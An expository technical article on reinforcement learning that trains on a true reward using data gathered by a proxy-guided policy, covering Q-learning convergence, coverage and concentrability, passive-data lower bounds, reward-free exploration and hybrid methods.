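# How data gathered under a proxy reward biases learning from the true reward

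## Learning from the true reward on data gathered by a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that designers define to represent what they want done. In many tasks, the true reward, which measures what they actually want, is hard to obtain or is zero almost everywhere. Designers often also have a proxy reward, which is easy to obtain and arrives at every step but agrees with the true reward only in part. One way to use both is to collect data with a policy guided by the proxy and train the policy meant for deployment on the true reward alone. The proxy still determines which situations the data contain, how often they occur and what follows them, so it can bias what the agent learns.

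### States, actions and values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$, whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value under the best possible policy, and an agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

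The running example is a task with two turns. At turn 1, "left" ends the episode with a true reward of 0.5, and "right" gives no reward and leads to turn 2. At turn 2, "up" gives a true reward of 0 and "down" gives 1, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$). The proxy favors left at turn 1 and up at turn 2. The policy that acts in the environment takes the action the proxy favors with probability 0.95 and the other action with probability 0.05.

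| Turn | Action | True reward | Optimal value $Q^*$ | Probability when the turn comes up | Share of episodes that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 1 | right | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | up | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 4.75% |
| 2 | down | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25% |

The best policy is right, then down, for a return of 1. The acting policy earns 0.4775 on average.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ without a model of the environment. The learner keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair. After each transition it changes the entry for the pair that has just occurred and leaves the rest alone:

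$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target in square brackets. That target includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose every entry starts at 0. Until the agent first chooses down, the target for right is 0 + max(0, 0) = 0, and right looks worse than left. Choosing down for the first time raises the entry for down, but that value reaches turn 1 only when the entry for right is updated later.

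Most modern agents also store their transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw training batches from it. The policy that produced the transitions is called the behavior policy, and the policy or value function trained on them is called the learner. When the two differ, the learning is off-policy.

### Why keep the two rewards apart

The main reason to gather data with a proxy is that the true reward can be expensive to measure. A person may need an hour to judge whether a robot has cleaned an office properly, while a camera can count visible dirt at every step for almost nothing, though it misses dirt swept under the rug. In a May 2016 post titled "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem of training an agent that sees its reward on only some episodes but is evaluated on all of them. If one judgment costs ten times as much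 as running one episode, judging every episode multiplies the cost of training by eleven, while judging one in ten doubles it. A cheaper proxy then has to guide the agent on the unjudged episodes. Sparse rewards create a similar need even when they are free to measure, because an agent that acts at random may never obtain one.

The same situation now arises with language models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert, and Qwen3-8B itself, prompted as a grader, supplied the proxy. Training directly on the expert's grades raised them by 39 points but used on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Training directly on the proxy recovered 8 percent of that gain before the expert's grades began to fall. In a second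 task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, the proxy recovered 39 percent of the corresponding gain. Both figures overstate what the proxy could achieve alone, since Ye and Benton used expert grades to find the best stopping point. They address the proxy's flaws by continuing to train against it while correcting it with fresh expert feedback. Separating the rewards instead allows the proxy to remain flawed, because it is kept out of the learning target.

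A common alternative is to add the proxy to the true reward and train on the sum. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, write the sum as $r = r^e + \lambda r^i$, where $r^e$ comes from the environment, $r^i$ is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and $\lambda$ is a weight. They argue that a large $\lambda$ distorts training and a small one fails to make the agent explore. Their method, decoupled learning, trains one policy on the sum, uses it to collect transitions, stores them with only $r^e$ as the reward, and trains a second policy on them.

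For this comparison only, suppose a proxy replaces the bonus in the running example and gives 1 for left, 0.5 for up and nothing for the other two actions. Left then totals $0.5 + \lambda$, while right followed by down totals 1. For every $\lambda$ above 0.5, the best policy for the sum is left, and more data only increase the learner's confidence in that choice. A novelty bonus fades, but *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a pair with $n$ visits reaches zero only after infinitely many visits, so it still affects the final policy under any real budget. A dirt counter or a learned grader does not fade unless the designers reduce its weight.

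### What the separation secures

With the proxy out of the target, every reward label in the buffer is correct. The agent may have gone left because of the proxy, but the buffer records 0.5 for it, which is what left is worth. One-step Q-learning offers a second protection, visible in the expected target for a given pair and a given table:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{target} \mid s,a] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

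The right-hand side does not depend on the behavior policy. Once the agent has taken $a$ in $s$, the environment alone determines the reward and the next state, and the maximum is taken over the learner's own table, whatever the agent does next. The right-hand side is the Bellman optimality operator, whose unique fixed point is $Q^*$ (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With $\gamma$ below 1, each exact application of the operator multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. The behavior policy affects only which entries the learner updates and how often.

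This reasoning assumes that the learner's state includes everything relevant to both the agent's choices and their outcomes. If the proxy depends on a sensor reading that the learner doesn't have, and that reading also predicts what happens next, then the times the agent chose $a$ are a selected sample, and their outcomes may not be typical.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 when rewards are bounded, each pair has its own entry, every pair occurs infinitely often, and the step sizes at the successive visits to each pair satisfy

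$$\sum_{n} \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n} \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first sum lets an entry move as far as needed from a bad starting value, and the second makes random errors average out. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit meets both conditions. The proof is for discounted tasks, but Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end, such as the two-turn example.

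Nothing here restricts why the agent visits a pair. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that Q-learning gives no guidance on how to choose the next action. A proxy can guide that choice. The transitions don't even need to form a continuous sequence. So if the behavior policy in the example runs forever with its 5 percent of deviations, all four entries converge to the optimal values in the table above, and the learner ends up choosing right, then down. The proxy does no lasting harm here, although it would make a combined learner settle on left permanently.

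### Which conditions fail in practice

Watkins and Dayan call the infinite number of visits the most important condition, and add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. A real run is finite, so in practice it matters how fast visits accumulate. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) writes the share of the data that falls on a pair as $d(s,a) = p(s)\,\beta(a \mid s)$, the frequency of the state times the probability that the behavior policy takes the action there. In a task with several steps, the proxy lowers both factors. In the example, 4.8 percent of decisions are made at turn 2, and 5 percent of those choose down, so the only action with a reward of 1 makes up 0.24 percent of the buffer.

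The agent therefore needs 400 episodes, on average, for its first down. The chance that it has none is 37 percent after 400 episodes and still 8 percent after 1,000. It also needs more episodes after the first down. With step size $1/n$ and no replay, the entry for right is the average of the zeros it received up to the first down and the ones it received later, so it passes 0.5 only when the ones outnumber the zeros, which takes 820 episodes in expectation. A behavior policy that chose actions uniformly at random would need 10 episodes.

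The problem is far worse in longer tasks. Random deviation gives every action some probability in the states that the agent reaches, but, as *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) stresses, coverage of the states must be ensured separately. If the best policy departs from the proxy three times in a row, a 5 percent deviation rate produces the whole sequence once in 8,000 attempts. A sequence of five departures occurs once in 3.2 million attempts, and a sequence of ten about once in ten trillion. The theorem's condition holds in all of these cases, but it has no practical use in the last.

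It can also fail outright. Designers often let a behavior policy deviate less as training goes on, and a policy that trains on the proxy tends to grow more certain of the proxy's choices anyway. Suppose the deviation probability at both turns is $1/(k+1)$ in the $k$th episode. The agent then goes right infinitely often, because those probabilities add up to infinity. It goes right and then down with probability $1/(k+1)^2$, and these probabilities add up to only about 0.64. The chance that it never takes down, in an endless run, is exactly one half:

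$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

*Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) shows that exploration may decay if the agent still visits every state infinitely often and the decay is slow enough for the step sizes. In the example, it would be enough to base the deviation rate at turn 2 on the number of visits to turn 2, so that the rate starts to fall only when the agent reaches that turn.

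Replay does not substitute for missing visits. In the example, it would speed up learning only once the buffer contains a down, because repeated passes can then carry down's value back to turn 1 without new episodes. Watkins and Dayan noted in 1992 that replaying old experience forever yields the best actions for the observed sample, not for the environment that produced it. Suppose the reward for down is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is still 1. If the buffer holds only one down, with a reward of 0, the learner will value down at 0 however many batches it draws.

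Almost no large application meets the requirement of one table entry per state-action pair. Neural networks use function approximation, in which states and actions share parameters, so an update for a common state also changes the estimates for rare ones. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* identify function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data as a dangerous combination. Any two are safe together, but all three can make the parameters diverge to infinity. Decoupled learning with a deep Q-network always combines all three. Constant step sizes, which are common, also violate the second sum in the step-size condition, but the proxy does not cause this.

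### Where bias enters

Missing behavior is the simplest source of bias. If the data never include right followed by down, no method can learn from them that this sequence has a reward of 1. Unlimited data solve this problem if the behavior policy keeps every action's probability above some fixed minimum, but not if the probability is zero or falls too fast. The amount of data needed grows with the ratio of how often the best policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the data. This ratio is 400 for down. Theorists call the largest such ratio the concentrability coefficient.

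Extrapolated values arise because a neural network outputs a value for down even if no transition contains it. If that value happens to be 3, the maximum in the target selects it and right appears to be worth 3. An agent that acted on its own estimates would soon try down, receive 1 and correct the error. When the proxy determines the agent's actions, the learner's estimates don't affect what the agent tries, so the learner can't correct the error this way. Here too, even unlimited data help only if they eventually include down.

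Skewed weighting is harmless in a table, where visits to left don't change the entry for right. It matters when the model cannot represent all the values at once. A model too coarse to distinguish up from down would fit a single value to turn 2. On the proxy's data, the best fit is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the learner would choose left. More data from the same behavior policy would make the estimate of 0.05 more precise, so the bias remains unless the model becomes more expressive or the learner reweights the data.

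The remaining source of bias is a learning target that includes the proxy's later choices. One-step Q-learning avoids this by taking the maximum at turn 2. Many other methods score an action by the rewards that followed it over several steps, and Watkins and Dayan caution that their theorem does not extend trivially to such updates. After right, the behavior policy goes up 95 times in 100, so the average return that follows right is 0.05. This average is a correct estimate of the value of right for an agent that keeps following the proxy. But a learner that uses it as the value of right will prefer left, even with a table, perfect labels, every action covered and infinitely many episodes.

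## Behavior that the proxy never reaches

The data are more likely to lack the best course of action entirely when the proxy steers the agent more strongly away from it, or when the best policy has to go against the proxy more times in a row.

### How a proxy leaves gaps

Some good behavior earns no proxy reward. If the office robot's camera sees only the floor, the robot gets the same proxy reward whether or not it wipes the desks, so it can discover desk-wiping only by chance. This is unlikely when the behavior takes several particular steps. A robot choosing randomly between two actions makes ten correct choices in a row in only one of 1,024 attempts on average. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner of an environment. A policy trained on the proxy is usually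 even less likely than a random one to find such behavior, because the robot can earn more proxy reward by spending that time collecting dirt from the floor.

A proxy can also penalize a step on the way to a good result. Suppose the proxy reward is the decrease in visible dirt. Lifting the rug exposes 5 units of dirt, for a reward of −5, and sweeping them up on the next step gives a reward of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from both steps is −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, while the return from leaving the rug alone is 0. The best policy for this proxy therefore never lifts the rug.

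The agent may also find an easy source of proxy reward and stay there. Suppose the proxy gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for each unit of dirt it picks up, and a drafty door lets in one unit per step. The robot can collect 1 per step at the door indefinitely. A twenty-step round trip to a room with 10 units of dirt would give up 20 units of reward to gain 10. The buffer then fills with millions of transitions that are correct but all come from the doorway.

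Training tends to widen such gaps. Many policies choose between two actions with a softmax, which gives the less favored action the probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in estimated proxy value and $T$ is a temperature that controls randomness. In the two-turn example, the 5 percent deviation rate corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about $2.9T$. If further training doubles $\Delta$ at both turns, the deviation rate falls to 1 in 362, and the frequency of "right, down" falls from one episode in 400 to one in about 131,000.

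Better exploration doesn't necessarily help an algorithm learn the true reward if it explores to maximize the proxy. Such an algorithm gains nothing from exploring a state further once it has enough evidence that the state can't raise the proxy return. Jin and colleagues say more generally that exploration guided by one reward is typically a poor way to gather data for others.

### The concentrability coefficient

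The ratio of 400 found earlier for down is one case of a measure that applies to any policy. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode run with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at turn $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the episodes in the data. The concentrability coefficient of $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

and the all-policy coefficient is the largest $C_\pi$ over every possible policy. A pair that $\pi$ never visits counts as 0, and a pair that $\pi$ visits but the data lack makes the coefficient infinite. With the episode shares of the running example, the coefficients are as follows.

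| Policy | Largest ratio | $C_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 / 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Right, then up | 1 / 0.0475 | 21 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 0.25 / 0.0025 | 100 |
| Right, then down | 1 / 0.0025 | 400 |

The all-policy coefficient is 400, because no policy can visit a pair more than once per episode and down is the rarest pair. It equals the best policy's coefficient only because the best policy happens to take the action that the proxy disfavors. If the true reward for down were 0.3 instead of 1, left would be the best policy, with a coefficient of 1.05, and the all-policy coefficient would still be 400.

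The coefficient limits how much an error can grow between the data and the learned policy. For any nonnegative error, the average over the pairs that $\pi$ visits at a given turn is at most $C_\pi$ times the average over the data. Suppose a learner is wrong by 1 about down and right about everything else. Its average error at turn 2 is only 0.0025 over the episodes in the buffer, which looks negligible in a training log, but it is 1 for a policy that always goes right and then down.

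Which coefficient has to be small depends on the algorithm. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou et al., 2022) notes that many results, particularly those for learners without pessimism, require a small all-policy coefficient, while guarantees for pessimistic learners need only the coefficient of one good policy to be small. If that coefficient is also infinite, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) says that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Such an assumption would connect the missing action to actions in the data. For instance, if designers knew that down is always worth twice as much as left, the learner could compute down's value of 1 without ever seeing that action. *Hybrid RL* also shows that when values are linear in known features, the data can cover the features well even where the visit ratio is infinite.

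The coefficient doesn't always grow exponentially with the number of choices that go against the proxy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a task with one state that always leads back to itself. A behavior policy that picks between two actions at random reproduces any given sequence of $H$ actions with probability $1/2^H$, yet each action appears in half of the transitions, so a modest dataset is enough to evaluate every policy. With a 5 percent deviation rate and five turns, the coefficient in such a task would be 20, because a value-based learner can combine transitions from different episodes to form the good sequence.

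The amount of data needed grows exponentially when each choice against the proxy is the only way to reach the next such choice, just as choosing right is the only way to reach turn 2 in the running example. The table extends the example in this way.

| Choices against the proxy in a row | Coefficient | Chance that 1,000 episodes contain none | Episodes for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
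| 1 | 20 | practically 0 | 59 |
| 2 | 400 | 8% | 1,197 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 88% | about 24,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 99.97% | about 9.6 million |

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the buffer contains no down actions. Two possible worlds differ only in the true reward for down, which is 1 in the good world and −1 in the bad one. The behavior policy follows the proxy, which is the same in both worlds, so any buffer without a down action is equally likely to come from either. Its labels are correct in both worlds, and a learner that trains on it must return the same policy in both.

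Let $p$ be the probability that the returned policy plays "right, down", and let it play left otherwise. (Playing "right, up" only adds to the loss, since it earns 0 where left earns 0.5.) In the good world the best return is 1 and the learner earns $p + 0.5(1-p)$. In the bad world the best return is 0.5, from left, and the learner earns $-p + 0.5(1-p)$. The losses are therefore

$$L_{\text{good}} = 0.5\,(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = 1.5\,p.$$

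A learner that always plays left loses 0.5 in the good world and nothing in the bad one. A learner that always plays "right, down" loses nothing in the good world and 1.5 in the bad one. If a learner plays "right, down" with probability $p$, the larger of its two losses, $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$, is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.25$, where both are 0.375. No algorithm can do better, because three quarters of $L_{\text{good}}$ plus one quarter of $L_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.375 for every $p$, and the larger loss can't be below a weighted average of the two.

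The argument also limits what a learner can guarantee before the buffer is collected. After 1,000 episodes, the buffer has about an 8 percent chance of lacking down, so the expected loss is at least 0.08 × 0.375, or 0.03, in one of the worlds, which may be tolerable. If reaching the uncertain reward takes five choices against the proxy instead of two, and the payoffs stay the same, there is a 73 percent chance that a million episodes won't include it, and no learner can guarantee an expected loss below 0.27.

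One visit to down is enough for the learner to tell the worlds apart here because its reward has no noise. If the reward varies from one visit to the next, the learner needs several visits, and each may take a great many episodes.

### The lower bound for passive data

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and episodes of $H$ steps. Expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, and individual rewards can be noisy. Designers must fix the behavior policy before collecting data and without knowing the environment, and the policy's choices may depend only on the current state. A learning algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound if, on every such task, it outputs a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with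 probability above $1-\delta$.

Their theorem for episodes of fixed length holds for any $S$, $A$ and $H$, any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ½ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Every sound algorithm needs at least

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". This holds for the best possible choice of behavior policy, and even if every action has a certain outcome. The discounted version has the same form, with $H+1$ in the exponent in place of $H$, without the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, and with $H$ standing for the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards too small to matter.

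For the proof, Xiao and colleagues design a combination lock, which is a chain of states where only one action leads onward and all others lead to a dead end. In each state, the correct action is the one the behavior policy takes least often. Every reward is zero except the one for the last correct action, which has variance 1 and a mean of $2\varepsilon$ in one version of the problem and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other. The least likely of $A$ actions has probability at most $1/A$, so an episode reaches the informative reward with probability at most $1/A^H$.

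The remaining step measures how different the two worlds look in the data. Each visit to the informative reward adds $8\varepsilon^2$ to the relative entropy, a standard measure of how well observations can separate two hypotheses, and nothing else in the data adds anything. If $N$ is the number of such visits in the whole dataset, a result known as the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality implies that in one of the two worlds

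$$\text{probability of failure} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\, e^{-8\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, any algorithm needs more than 20 visits in expectation. A behavior policy that picks between two actions at random needs at least 644 episodes to provide that many expected visits to the end of a five-step lock.

Xiao and colleagues also show that the bound is worse for any non-uniform policy. The factor $A$ for each step becomes the inverse of the smallest action probability, which is 20 for a policy with a 5 percent deviation rate. The five-step lock then requires 64 million episodes.

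A policy that trains on a proxy doesn't quite fit the theorem's assumptions, because it changes as it learns about the environment, but the last step of the proof still applies. The two worlds differ only in the true reward, so a policy that never uses the true reward makes the same visits in both, and the inequality holds for whatever number of visits the proxy produces. That number can be high. If the proxy favors the correct action at every step of the lock, 77 percent of episodes reach the end, and the minimum drops to 26 episodes. The exponential number of episodes is a worst case, which a proxy approaches to the extent that it opposes the true reward along the path to the end of the lock.

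The problem remains even when the behavior policy has a high return. Xiao and colleagues prove that the same exponential bound applies when the behavior policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best return. In the lock, a policy that never gets past the first step earns 0 when the best possible return is $2\varepsilon$, so it is nearly optimal, but its data contain nothing about how to improve. Data collected under a proxy can therefore have respectable true returns and still lack the behavior that would raise them. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising results on offline benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. Results on such data would show little about learning from data collected under a flawed proxy.

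The bound is close to the number of episodes actually needed. For discounted tasks, Xiao and colleagues show that a learner that estimates transition probabilities by counting can succeed on uniformly random data with a number of episodes that is also exponential in the smaller of $S$ and $H$, so passive data are workable if either number is small. If designers have a simulator that can start in any state, they can sample every state-action pair directly, which removes the exponential term and requires a number of samples roughly proportional to $S \times A$.

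### Exploring without any reward

Without such a simulator, designers can still fill the gaps by adjusting how they collect data based on what they have found so far. In reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced, the agent first explores without any reward function. It then receives one and must compute a good policy from the stored data, with no further interaction. The dataset is meant to work for every reward function, so it can't depend on the quality of a proxy.

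The algorithm has four steps:

1. For every state and every time step, it creates an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm called EULER then learns to reach the state.
2. At the target state, it replaces the learned action with a uniformly random one, so that each action there gets its turn.
3. It collects the final dataset by repeatedly picking one of the learned policies at random and running it for an episode.
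4. It estimates the transition probabilities from this dataset and, for any reward function it receives, computes a near-optimal policy in the estimated environment.

In the running example, one of the artificial goals is to be at turn 2 at the second step. The policy for this goal learns to go right, and step 2 makes it choose up or down at random. Counting the end of an episode as a third state gives six combinations of state and time step, so this goal supplies one final episode in six. Once EULER has learned to go right, down appears in at least one episode in twelve, compared with one in 400 under the proxy.

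Jin and colleagues prove that for every state that some policy can reach with more than a small probability, the visit ratio is at most $2SAH$ for all actions and all policies. That is 24 in the example. They leave out states that no policy reaches often, because such states can hardly affect the return. The number of exploration episodes, for tasks whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, is at most

$$c\left[\frac{H^5 S^2 A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^4 A H^7\,\iota^3}{\varepsilon}\right], \qquad \iota = \log\frac{SAH}{p\,\varepsilon},$$

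where $c$ is a constant and $p$ is the allowed probability of failure. With this many episodes, the algorithm finds policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary picks them after seeing earlier results.

The amount of data needed now grows polynomially, whereas with passive data it grew exponentially, but the formula is not a practical guide to how much to collect. With 100 states and 10 steps, the second term is larger than the first unless $\varepsilon$ is below about one in a million. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Doubling the horizon multiplies the first term by 32 and the second by 128, ignoring logarithms. With passive data, the same doubling raises the five-step lock's 3.2 million to ten trillion. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) describes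 how later algorithms reduced the leading term from $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

Part of the data requirement comes from generality that a designer with one true reward doesn't need. Jin and colleagues prove that any method that has to work for every reward function needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $S$ more than learning from one known reward. The extra factor arises because a future reward could depend on any difference between possible next states, so the data must be enough to estimate the whole distribution over them. Jin and colleagues left open whether a single fixed reward that remains hidden during exploration would need fewer episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues for a closely related case, with a limited number $N$ of reward functions.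 The number of episodes it needs grows with $H^3SA\log(N)/\varepsilon^2$, without the extra factor of $S$.

One advantage of reward-free exploration when the true reward is hard to measure is that designers can wait to measure it until exploration is over. If each state-action pair has a fixed reward at each time step and a person can judge single steps, one judgment per state, action and time step is enough. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that makes at most 4,000 judgments, however many episodes the agent has run. A person who can only grade whole episodes would not get this saving.

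The method also discards any useful guidance from the proxy, assumes a table of states small enough to visit one by one, and requires the agent to try everything it can reach. Jiang and Xie point out that experimenting with whatever decisions an algorithm selects can have serious consequences when the environment includes patients, students or customers.

### Adding the learner's own actions

Hybrid methods keep the old data and let the learner collect some of its own. Their theory starts from a weakness of offline learning that remains even when the data contain everything the best policy does. Song and colleagues illustrate it with a two-step task from earlier work. From the start state A, the best policy goes to state B, where both actions give a reward of 1. In state C, one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the data cover only A and B, so they don't show which is which. A learner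 that knows only that one of the actions in C gives 1 considers B and C equally good. If it chooses C, it may then pick the wrong action and get no reward. Trying each action in C once would show which one gives the reward, but an offline learner can't do that.

Song and colleagues' algorithm, Hy-Q, repeats a simple cycle. The learner acts greedily on its current value estimates, adds the resulting transitions to a second dataset, and refits its estimates to the old and new data together. To measure progress, they use the Bellman error, which is the difference between a value estimate and its one-step target. If $f$ is the highest value the learner currently estimates for the start of an episode, its loss splits into two parts:

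$$V^{*} - V^{\text{learner}} = \underbrace{(V^{*} - f)}_{\text{best policy underrated}} + \underbrace{(f - V^{\text{learner}})}_{\text{own policy overrated}}$$

Small Bellman errors on the old data keep the first part small, as long as the old data cover the best policy. The learner's own episodes keep the second part small. If the learner overrates its policy, following that policy produces transitions that contradict the estimate, and the next fit corrects the estimate. Hy-Q doesn't explore deliberately. In each round, either the learner's estimates are accurate along its own path and it is done, or it gathers data that differ from what it had.

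The running example shows an error that hybrid learning can't repair. Suppose the old buffer contains no examples of the action down, and the model estimates its value as 0. The estimated value of going right is then 0 and of going left 0.5, so the learner goes left in every episode. It earns the predicted 0.5, so no new transition contradicts its estimates. The learner's own actions correct only overestimates, which is also part of why networks tend to learn better from data they have generated themselves.

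If the old buffer contains even one down action, the first fit values both down and right at 1, and the learner goes right, then down, in its next episode. After 1,000 episodes of proxy data, the buffer has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one down action. The hybrid learner therefore needs the proxy to reach the good behavior only occasionally, and can then learn to repeat it.

Song and colleagues prove that Hy-Q finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using a total of

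$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2\, V_{\max}^2\, H^3\, d\, \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

old and new samples, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of value functions that the model can represent. The number $d$, called the bilinear rank, describes roughly how many independent kinds of error the learner can discover by trying different policies. The factor $\kappa$ measures coverage by comparing the model's Bellman errors on the best policy's path with those on the old data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\kappa^2$ is at most $H$ times the concentrability coefficient, which makes it at most 800 in the running example and possibly infinite if down is missing.

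The theorem assumes that $\kappa$ is finite and $d$ is small. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimal values and the result of an exact update to any of its own value functions (Bellman completeness). The old data must also remain a substantial share of the data used in every fit. If that share shrinks as new data accumulate, the estimates for the best policy's path can get worse before the learner reaches it.

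Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. With 100,000 old transitions, it learned nearly ten times faster than Random Network Distillation, a standard method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It performed well even when half of the old transitions came from a random policy. But the other half came from an expert, so the old data included transitions that reached the rewards. Those would be missing from data gathered under a proxy that leads the agent away from the rewards.

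Learners that explore on their own don't depend on this. An optimistic learner values each poorly known action at the highest value the evidence allows. Given an upper limit of 1 on rewards, it values the untried action down at 1 and tries it in its first episodes, even with a buffer that contains only left. Song and colleagues note that for many models beyond small tables, there is no known computationally efficient way to implement this optimism, and they designed Hy-Q to work without it.

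Whether old data reduce the number of samples needed, compared with exploring from scratch, depends on the setting. Song and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xie and colleagues that old data bring no statistical improvement in tabular tasks. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) also studies the tabular case but argues that old data provably help.

*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) combines old data with optimistic exploration while protecting the learner from bad data. It covers tasks in which the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. The learner keeps two estimates of the weights, one from its own interaction alone and one that also uses the old data, and relies on whichever is more reliable at the time. Over $K$ episodes of its own, its total loss stays within the guarantee for learning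 without old data, which grows with $dH^2\sqrt{K}$. The loss grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ if the old data are plentiful, cover all directions of the feature space well enough, and come from a sufficiently similar environment.

When the proxy data come from the task's own environment, the last condition holds automatically, leaving only coverage to check. Zhang and Sinclair's coverage measure depends on the direction in feature space about which the old data contain the least information, so data from a proxy that always avoids the same states can be worthless by this measure. The learner then has to explore as much as it would without the old data. If the old data come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, designers must also know an upper limit on the mismatch, and when coverage is low, the mismatch they can tolerate shrinks in proportion to the coverage. The analysis assumes that the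 reward function is known, although Zhang and Sinclair expect nearly identical results when the learner has to estimate it. In that case, every new episode requires measuring the true reward, an expense the proxy was supposed to avoid.

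## Wrong values for actions missing from the data

A neural network can greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from the data. The learner then chooses that action and can perform worse than the policy that collected the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

### How one untried action spoils a familiar state

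Suppose the office robot chooses how hard to press its brush on a stain, from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$. The true value of pressing with force $a$ is $a$ when $a \le 0.6$ and −1 when $a > 0.6$, because the brush scratches the floor above 0.6. The proxy penalizes battery use, so the behavior policy never presses with a force above 0.4.

The learner fits a straight line to these data and obtains $\hat Q(a) = a$. The fit is exact and would remain so on any transitions held out from the buffer for testing. The line's maximum over all actions is at $a = 1$, where it predicts 1 but the robot would receive −1. The best action, $a = 0.6$, is worth 0.6, and the best action in the data is worth 0.4.

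Bootstrapping carries the error one step back. Suppose the robot reaches the stain from a doorway, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9. The target for approaching the stain is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but it should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the robot could instead empty a bin at the doorway for a reward of 0.7, that would be better, but it would still choose the stain because of the 0.9 estimate. It would then press with full force and get a discounted return of −0.9. The buffer may contain both doorway actions thousands of times with perfect labels, and further visits would only reinforce the estimate of 0.9.

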